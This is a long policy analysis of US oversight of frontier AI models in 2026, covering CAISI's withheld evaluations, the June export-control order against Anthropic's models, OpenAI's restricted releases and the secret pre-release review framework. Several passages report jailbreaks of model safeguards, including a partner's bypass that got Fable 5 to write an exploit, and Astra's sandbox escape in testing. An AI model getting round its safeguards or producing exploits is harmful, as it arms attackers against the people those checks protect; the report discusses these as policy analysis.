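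Waiting does much less good with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits. Publishing this result may have attracted a few attackers, but it also warned everyone else about a tool that attackers already had.

Some details should stay secret even after a problem is fixed, such as the test questions, or a transcript in which a model writes a working exploit or explains a step in making a pathogen. A summary can leave these out. When Scale AI published its DualChem chemistry results, it reported that models got about half the answers right. It also found, according to FedScoop, that they were no more likely to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit. Those results can help a company choose a model, but they would give almost no help to someone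 trying to make a chemical weapon.

Publishing a score can still do some harm by showing a foreign intelligence service which model is worth stealing. This is a good reason to publish nothing before release, when even the model's existence may be secret, but a much weaker one afterwards, since developers advertise their models' abilities themselves. After release, CAISI could publish which version it tested, the scores, whether the safeguards held and whether the developer fixed the problems testers found. The American and British institutes published much of this about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept cooperating, although the institutes reported that testers had got past Sonnet's safeguards.

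### Two directors in three months

The halt drew more suspicion because the center had already lost one director and soon lost another. Transformer attributes Collin Burns's removal in April partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, his former employer. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports a milder account from the Commerce Department, which chose Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

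The political explanation seems more likely than a conflict of interest, though it rests on press reports rather than documents. A director who had recently worked for Anthropic would have had an obvious conflict when CAISI tested Anthropic's models, but the department apparently did not make that argument. Ties to a developer also did not generally disqualify people, since CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models.

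The evidence about Fall is weaker. Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. But when the department introduced Fall in April as "the next Director" and praised the "scientific leadership" Fall would bring, it did not mention a short stay. Khanna calls Fall's departure a resignation in one passage and a removal by the White House in another. Quartz (2026) notes that nobody gave a reason. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still the center's acting director.

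### The line to the White House

In theory, CAISI's staff report through Raman to Lutnick. In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center, according to a Commerce official. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the department and wanted the center's leaders closer to the people making decisions on AI.

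The Associated Press, citing two former officials, added in November that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. The officials requested anonymity to protect current staff. They may have been describing the same change, either before a formal transfer or in place of one.

The critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass an AI company or contradict the president. No law guarantees the center's independence, though the story calls it "independent". Its duties are not written into statute, and it is part of a department whose secretary answers to the president. The main protection for its findings was its distance from the White House and its habit of publishing them, and it has now lost much of both. Cairncross, who reportedly helped to stop the reports, would also supervise some of the people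 who write them.

The opposite reading is that the change may give the center more influence. Transformer found that the center's tests had little effect on the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models. People who report to the president's advisers can object before such a decision is made. Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that it may also make funding easier to get. The British institute has similarly close ties to its government and still publishes evaluations.

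No source describes an official changing a test result, and the cost comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests that, at least until May, CAISI could publish figures that did not suit Lutnick's message. The documented interference concerns which results the public may see. It matters most for unreleased American models, because outsiders cannot rerun those tests. If the center had to publish a summary of every test within a fixed time after a model's release, the public would notice a missing result even if the center's staff worked closely with the White House.

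## The export-control order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department kept Anthropic's two newest models from nearly all their users. The department seems never to have published the technical evidence behind the order. Outsiders know about the case mainly from three letters that reporters obtained, Anthropic's posts, and anonymous sources on both sides, most of whom had a reason to make their side look good.

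### The launch and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that passed most cybersecurity questions to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that use its models to find and fix software flaws. By then, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the program, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

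Officials had seen the model before the launch. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. It says none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. A source at the company told Axios that Anthropic had also received explicit approval to release the model (*Anthropic's Fable 5 scramble*, 2026). It is unclear who gave this approval or what it meant. No law required it, and in 2024 the testing center had expressly declined to judge whether the models it tested were fit for release.

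On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but it also develops competing models. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's side who said the administration had asked for feedback, so Amazon may not have volunteered the warning.

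According to Fortune (2026), White House officials referred Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy described the flaw and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies. By the next evening, his warning had led to action against Anthropic alone.

Officials had considered export controls against Anthropic some weeks earlier. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that they were concerned about a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos. Anthropic cut the company off, and the officials did not impose the controls. They may therefore have expected Anthropic to give way again when they called about Fable 5.

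### The calls and the letter of 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent met with other senior officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

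The two sides disagree about most of what happened in between. Anthropic gave its version in its statement that night and through the source who spoke to Axios. The administration's version comes partly from a 13 June post by David Sacks, its former AI adviser. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes the post, which Sacks presented as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. The rest comes from unnamed officials, as reported by Cai and Haslett and in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

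| | Anthropic's side | The administration's side |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the company | Officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes | Officials tried to reach Amodei after their morning meeting and heard that he was unavailable |
| Evidence | The government gave only verbal evidence of one narrow flaw | The NSA had looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof" |
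| Response to the warning | The company asked what the threat was so that it could fix it | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model |
| Seriousness | Other public models could do the same things | A way around the barrier to a "cyberweapon" is serious by definition |
| The order | A misunderstanding, and out of proportion | A last resort after officials had begged for hours |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The letter came a little over four hours after the one o'clock call. Officials who thought a dangerous tool was available could reasonably have seen that as a long refusal, while engineers who had to reproduce a flaw could have found it far too little time. Amodei asked for more time and information, and both sides agree on the main fact, that he did not promise to withdraw the model.

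Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence is strong but incomplete. By that night the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order and had compared the results with those of other models, so it knew roughly what the flaw was, but not whether officials had other evidence. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the flaw. If the suspicion influenced the decision, Anthropic was arguing about the wrong problem, and repairing Fable 5's filters would not have addressed the White House's concern about Mythos.

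The letter did little to clear this up. Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any "foreign person" anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited the risk of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Both descriptions seem accurate, since he named the kind of risk the regulation requires but gave no facts to support it.

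The written order allowed American citizens to keep using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing that the order would take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, so he intended a broader restriction than his written order imposed.

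### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic published its fullest answer 18 days later in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. It also gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded.

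Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government had overreacted to Amazon's report. She had read the report, but had received it from Anthropic. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed a letter asking officials to lift the restrictions, though most of them had probably not seen the report.

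The administration's best reply is that the particular flaws mattered less than the failure of Anthropic's filters. Anthropic had justified a public release by promising that the filters would keep Mythos's hacking abilities out of reach. If a partner could get around them within two days, a hostile intelligence service might find a more dangerous way to do so. That is a fair reason to investigate quickly, but a weaker one for withdrawing one company's model while similar abilities remain available in others. No official has publicly produced an example of Fable 5 doing something that only Mythos could do.

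Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on how to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first measure. It might score higher on the last two, because Anthropic had described the technique to officials as relatively simple. The two sides could therefore have used the scale to identify what they disagreed about, but it would not have settled whether to act.

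### The legal basis

An is-informed letter is a private notice from BIS telling one company that it needs a license for specified exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department usually writes to a maker of chips or chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, keeps the letter private, and often issues a public rule later. Such letters are useful when publicity would warn the customer, and they let the department act without first explaining itself to anyone except the recipient.

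The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that Lutnick cited. One is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on "emerging" or "foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is 15 CFR 744.22(b), a regulation that lets BIS require a license for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries will get it.

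To use either power, the department had to treat the model as something the export rules cover. The most likely category is "technology", which the rules define as information required to develop, produce or use some other product. Lutnick did not say what that product was. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered model weights but not models themselves.

The department also had to show that somebody was exporting the model, and its position on this point was especially new. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's computers run the model and send back only the answer, not the weights. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of software is not an export if the user does not obtain the source code or underlying technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also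 considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The order probably had a stronger legal basis where it applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers. Export rules have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, and some of those engineers presumably work directly with the weights and code. But the order covered every foreign user in every country, while the regulation is about specific countries such as China and Russia.

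Lawfare, a legal publication, still considered the framework "facially plausible", and Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its fear. A foreign spy who gets a working exploit from a chatbot can do the same harm whether or not the model's weights have left the country. That is a good argument for Congress to extend the law, but a court could accept it and still find that the existing law does not cover remote access.

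### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

No court has ruled on the government's legal theory. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington; Anthropic was not a party. According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, Legion said the order had cut off its developers in Canada and threatened its survival, and asked the judge to set the order aside. The government lifted the controls a week later, and *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the suit. Anthropic had the most to gain from a ruling, but it was negotiating with the department and publicly thanked the administration for its help. A company in that position has little reason to sue, so the government may be able to use the same theory again without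 a court examining it.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind it and the names of the agencies and contractors that had prepared them. They also asked when officials had first told Anthropic of their concern, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as section 4817 requires before it identifies a technology for control.

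Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order had not gone through interagency review, and that Kessler said is-informed letters did not need it. Ordinary license applications go to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy for review. Kessler would not confirm Jassy's role and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

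That answer is hard to reconcile with other accounts. A White House official had credited the NSA with checking Amazon's findings, and Transformer found that CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers were as impressed by the old safeguards as by the new ones. If so, the agency that Kessler named as the source of the technical judgment thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. But CAISI may not have tested the old version until after the order.

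### The way out

Over the next two weeks, officials learned a good deal about Anthropic's safeguards. The company sent engineers to Washington, and its technical staff met with officials almost daily. According to Wingrove and Metz, Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction, while co-founder Tom Brown met with Lutnick. Lutnick addressed his next two letters to Brown.

| Date | What Lutnick allowed or required | Reason given | What he reserved |
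|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | A license for any foreign person's access to Mythos or Fable | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | The requirement applied "until further notice" |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 without a license for listed partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees | "Significant progress" and appropriate safeguards | The right to change the license rules and the list of partners |
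| 30 June | Both models without a license | Anthropic's commitments and a new evaluation of the risk | The right to impose the requirement again |

The list of 26 June covered more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Officials restored the version with fewer safeguards first because they could choose who received it. The letter did not mention Fable 5, which anyone could have used.

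For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and by Anthropic's account of the flaw, users gained little safety in return. The change may still have been worthwhile for the company, which needed to show officials that it had done something specific.

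In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives three: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department may require licenses again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

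Anthropic's own list is more specific. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff will help them test both. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It will also share its reports on misuse with them before publication and set aside computing power for their research. Some of this is work that Anthropic had already been doing with the government for nearly two years, and the company does not say which parts are new.

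The duty to report malicious activity could produce a great deal of information or very little, depending on what counts. Anthropic described its model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom surely try to misuse it every day. Officials will receive more than they can read if every attempt must be reported, but they may not hear of a new method until it has done damage if the duty covers only confirmed attacks. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the detailed terms remain undisclosed and that the letter contains no criteria for bringing the controls back. The firm represented Legion, but the quoted parts of the letter support both points.

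### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI also had to restrict a model that month, but it dealt with the government differently. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. Cairncross's office and the White House science office then asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

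On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each participant. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. The difference matters because approval would mean that officials decide who gets a commercial product. OpenAI had expected to release the model in stages, but not under such tight limits, and it said this kind of process should not become the default.

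OpenAI also published some of the information officials would have wanted. In tests on two web browsers, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. After further testing and talks, the White House cleared a general release. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives 9 July as the expected date. The restriction lasted about two weeks, and no customer lost a tool they were already using.

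Anthropic, like OpenAI, gave officials early access to its model, letting the government test Fable 5 before the launch. OpenAI's main advantage was that officials raised their concern before the release. Early access prevents a sudden withdrawal only if the officials who see the model will also decide whether it is safe, or at least talk to those who will.

OpenAI's case also left less of a public record. Anthropic received a letter that reporters could quote, lawyers could criticize and a customer could challenge in court, but nobody seems to have published a written request to OpenAI. In their August letter, printed in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), the five Democratic senators also asked what legal authority supports changes that officials request informally, and how the government records them. They asked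 how a company could present technical evidence in its defense and what would protect its confidential information when it did.

### Whether companies will share more

The export-control order gave developers a strong reason to let officials see new models early. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the president's executive order of 2 June. Anthropic promised officials more access than before, though OpenAI had already been briefing them.

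A developer can give the government access to a model without being candid about its weaknesses. Anthropic had been fairly open. It said at launch that some jailbreaks would probably work, and it let outsiders look for them, but it still lost both models over one report of a narrow flaw. If another developer found a similar flaw a week after launch, its lawyers would have to consider whether telling the government might get the product pulled from the market that evening. Anthropic's promise covers "significant" jailbreaks. The company will usually be the first to decide which ones qualify, and it will be tempted to class a doubtful case as minor.

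Staying silent about a flaw is also risky for a developer, because a partner may find the same flaw and call the White House. A developer that reports it first can include a fix and a comparison with other models, which Anthropic had to put together after the decision. This should encourage developers to report flaws that outsiders are likely to find. It gives them much less reason to report flaws that only their own engineers could discover, which may be the ones officials most need to hear about.

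Amazon's part in the case could also change how developers treat their partners. Large customers and cloud providers are good sources for the government because they have early access to models and the skill to test them. Some also sell competing models, and could report a rival's flaw while keeping quiet about their own. Jassy apparently warned Bessent about the whole industry instead, but officials acted only against Anthropic. A developer that fears such reports could give fewer partners early access, or require them to bring every finding to the developer first. Either change would make officials more dependent on what the developer chose to tell them.

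## The confidential review framework of 2026

Officials dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 without an agreed procedure, because the government was still writing one. On 2 June, in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, President Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a process for reviewing the most capable models before release. The agencies met the deadline, but the White House decided not to publish the process.

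### What section 3 provides for

Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, first requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to learn how its own model scored.

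The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would fall below the threshold.

The agencies must also work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two sides jointly choose "trusted partners". These organizations receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

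Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", which may be much earlier than its public release. Press reports often describe them as the period before the public release. A developer that planned to give a model to banks and software companies on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September, but might not release it to the public until November. The order does not limit how long the partner stage can last or set a date by which officials must tell the developer what they found.

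### The six protections

Section 3 makes the government's access subject to six kinds of "appropriate" requirements, but leaves their content to the framework. These requirements would have to be specific to be of much use to a developer.

| Protection | What it would have to specify |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Which agencies and contractors may see the model and the test results |
| Cybersecurity | Where the model runs, whether its weights ever leave the developer's computers, and how soon the developer hears of a break-in |
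| Insider risk | How many people get access, who vets them, what the logs record, and when someone who has seen the model may join a competitor |
| Intellectual property | Who owns the test data and any improvements, and whether officials may train other models on the model's answers |
| Use | Whether officials may use what they learn for anything else, such as an export-control order or an intelligence operation |
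| Nondisclosure | How officials answer Congress and FOIA requests, how long the duty lasts, and what happens if someone breaks it |

The limit on use could add the most, because the main secrecy statutes do not provide one.

The executive order also contains a standard clause that prevents anyone from enforcing it in court. A developer whose secrets leaked would therefore have to rely on a contract or on general trade secret law.

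Axios reports, citing people whom officials briefed, that the framework requires high-security storage for the models, detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access during the review. Axios does not specify whose employees. These measures address cybersecurity and insider risk, but the report mentions no limit on use.

Secure storage matters because the review would bring several companies' secrets together. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract hackers. Critics raised a similar concern about the reports that BIS planned to collect in 2024. The Service also expects participants to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results, so the government may hold more than a temporary copy of a model.

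### Intelligence or civilian leadership

Under the 2023 order, the Commerce Department collected the developers' reports, and from 2024 its testing center examined their models. Trump gave the lead on the 2026 framework to the Treasury, the Defense Department through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through CISA. These departments only have to consult Commerce, through the director of NIST.

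Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reports that the initial draft mentioned the Commerce Secretary without the wording about NIST. The added wording shifts the department's role toward its measurement scientists and away from BIS, but Lutnick still used export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

There is a good case for letting the NSA judge models' hacking ability. A useful benchmark needs realistic targets and some knowledge of what attackers can already do, and much of that knowledge is secret. The NSA can compare a model with the tools that hostile states have, and a public test cannot. CAISI also lacks money. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the center needs $84 million a year, more than five times its budget, to do its work under Trump's AI Action Plan.

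The law firm Ropes & Gray sees two problems with this arrangement. Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet them, and the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can when the government sets a standard. Foreign developers may also be reluctant to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and their own governments may object.

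The NSA may also want to use the models itself. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum that, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own professionals. The NSA spies on foreign networks and could find a model's hacking skills, and the software flaws it discovers, very useful. It therefore has interests beyond how soon organizations such as hospitals can use the model to fix their computers.

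A civilian center has fewer such conflicts. CAISI also covers biology and chemistry, already works with the main developers and can deal openly with foreign institutes. According to a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI and making it the government's premier institution for evaluating frontier models. OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer CAISI, which cannot compel it to do anything, but it also has experience with the center's testing.

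In practice the government has needed both. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6 and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. It seems sensible for the NSA to set the threshold for hacking while CAISI handles most of the testing and the contact with companies, but the order doesn't guarantee this division. According to Axios, the framework assigns the review to officials from various parts of the administration instead of a single office. A developer may therefore face the same problem Anthropic did in June, when the people who had tested its model were not the ones who decided what to do about it.

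### From 90 days to 30

Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for access 90 days before release. Defense One reports that the administration abandoned that version in May, two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist*, Trump feared that the longer window would hold back AI development.

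The companies' objection to a 90-day review was reasonable. Developers usually release a model about two months after they finish training it, so a 90-day review would have delayed the release even if the developer had submitted the model the day training ended. A 30-day review can run while the company's engineers are still working on the safeguards.

But the shorter 30-day period limits what testers can do. In 2025, UK AISI and OpenAI took about three months to go through repeated rounds of testing and fixes. In 30 days, officials can measure a model's capabilities and perhaps check one or two rounds of fixes.

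At a briefing in August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit model versions as close as possible to the public release. This should make the results more accurate, since unfinished models, like the early version of o1, can be hard to test. It also means officials are likely to find problems when the company has a launch date and little time to fix them.

### The August briefing

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff went over the finished version with companies on 4 August. Attendees included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation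 framework* (2026).

The companies also learned that the White House would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials nevertheless planned a public event to promote it later that month. Some in the industry worried that firms left out of the discussions would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

According to Axios's sources, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. This definition could be broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities, or it could just be vague. A developer whose model is strong in biology but average at hacking would have to ask whether the model is covered.

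The framework excludes open models and explicitly states that it does not restrict them after release. Nvidia took part in the meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of open models. Huang had been in Washington the week before to see Trump and Lutnick, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer cannot recall an open model once it is released, so reviewing it beforehand matters more than it does for a closed one. The practical loss is limited because Chinese companies make the most capable open models and would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA, but the gap will grow if an American company releases a strong open model.

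### The review of Astra

On the evening Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right". Three weeks later, as IBTimes UK points out, OpenAI was objecting to officials' control over who could use GPT-5.6 first.

Altman sounded happier in July, when the model was about to become generally available. He told CNBC that officials "would test and find things", according to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*. OpenAI made "many changes" as a result, but in other cases argued that the behavior was good. He also praised the officials' technical ability. His account suggests that the officials did real testing, though OpenAI did not want to quarrel with them and Altman did not say what had changed.

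Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was a more serious test. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety rules. According to *ألتمان*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a complete attack given only a general goal.

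In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control of the system. OpenAI had paused parts of the model's development in August, when early results suggested it might reach the critical level. The company planned to limit the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

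According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for the previous model. That is a large improvement, but one attempt in twelve still worked. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries:

1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51.

Attempts are not really independent, since a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones. OpenAI also has other defenses, such as banning accounts. An official reviewing Astra would want to know which attempts succeeded and what the model did next, but cannot learn either from the published percentage.

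Altman confirmed on 2 September that the administration had reviewed Astra. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he called the review productive and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He gave the interview at a government conference in North Carolina where Lutnick had interviewed him on stage, so he was unlikely to criticize the review there.

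The public knows very little else about the review. Altman did not say how long it lasted, which agencies took part, what they found or whether any changes followed. The American and British institutes published much more in 2024 about o1, a far less dangerous model. OpenAI's announcement remains the main evidence on Astra, and outsiders cannot check it against the government's findings.

Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI presented this as its own decision, and developers can still apply stricter standards than the government does, at least when they find the problem first.

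### How voluntary the review is

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, permit or clearance for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement, but they keep their powers under other laws, including the export-control law that Lutnick used in June. Defense One summarizes the provision as a ban on such requirements, which is broader than the text.

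A company that declines a review breaks no rule, but lawyers expect it to face other risks. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Ropes & Gray adds that a voluntary program can become a standard of care once most of an industry joins. For example, if a hacker used an unreviewed model to attack a bank, the bank's lawyers would ask why the model's developer had skipped the review.

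Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made the threat fairly explicit in July when he mentioned the bureau's "tools" to Congress. The White House takes a milder line. According to Axios, it said that month that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had held the model back at officials' request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's rules.

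That comparison is partly fair, because officials have influenced the timing of a release and the choice of its first customers even though Trump's order requires nothing. Biden's order required companies to report their test results but gave officials no say in when a model came out.

No developer seems to have publicly refused a review, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. The events of June make the risk hard for Anthropic or OpenAI to ignore. A smaller company with a less capable model could probably release it without contacting anyone. The choice is hardest for a company close to the threshold, because the threshold is secret and the company can be certain which side it is on only by approaching the government.

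### The attempts to get the text

Twenty-eight organizations, including the liberal Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. In the letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some passages, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They argued that Congress needed the same information because it was considering its own rules for frontier models.

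The signers also argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes a similar case. The effect on open-source developers is probably limited for now, since the framework does not cover their models. The disadvantage is clearer for a company catching up with the leaders. Its competitors already know what officials will ask for and can plan their launches around it, while the company may have to change its own schedule at the last minute.

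Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had already requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August, and sued four agencies on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, presents the group's view that the government set up the process without legal authority. That view may go too far for a program in which companies invite officials to look at a model. Legal authority is a better question to raise about the selection of customers, where a government decision can keep a product from someone who wants to buy it.

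The White House science office soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of the text blacked out and learned little except that the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied by letter that it would withhold every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list that came with the letter.

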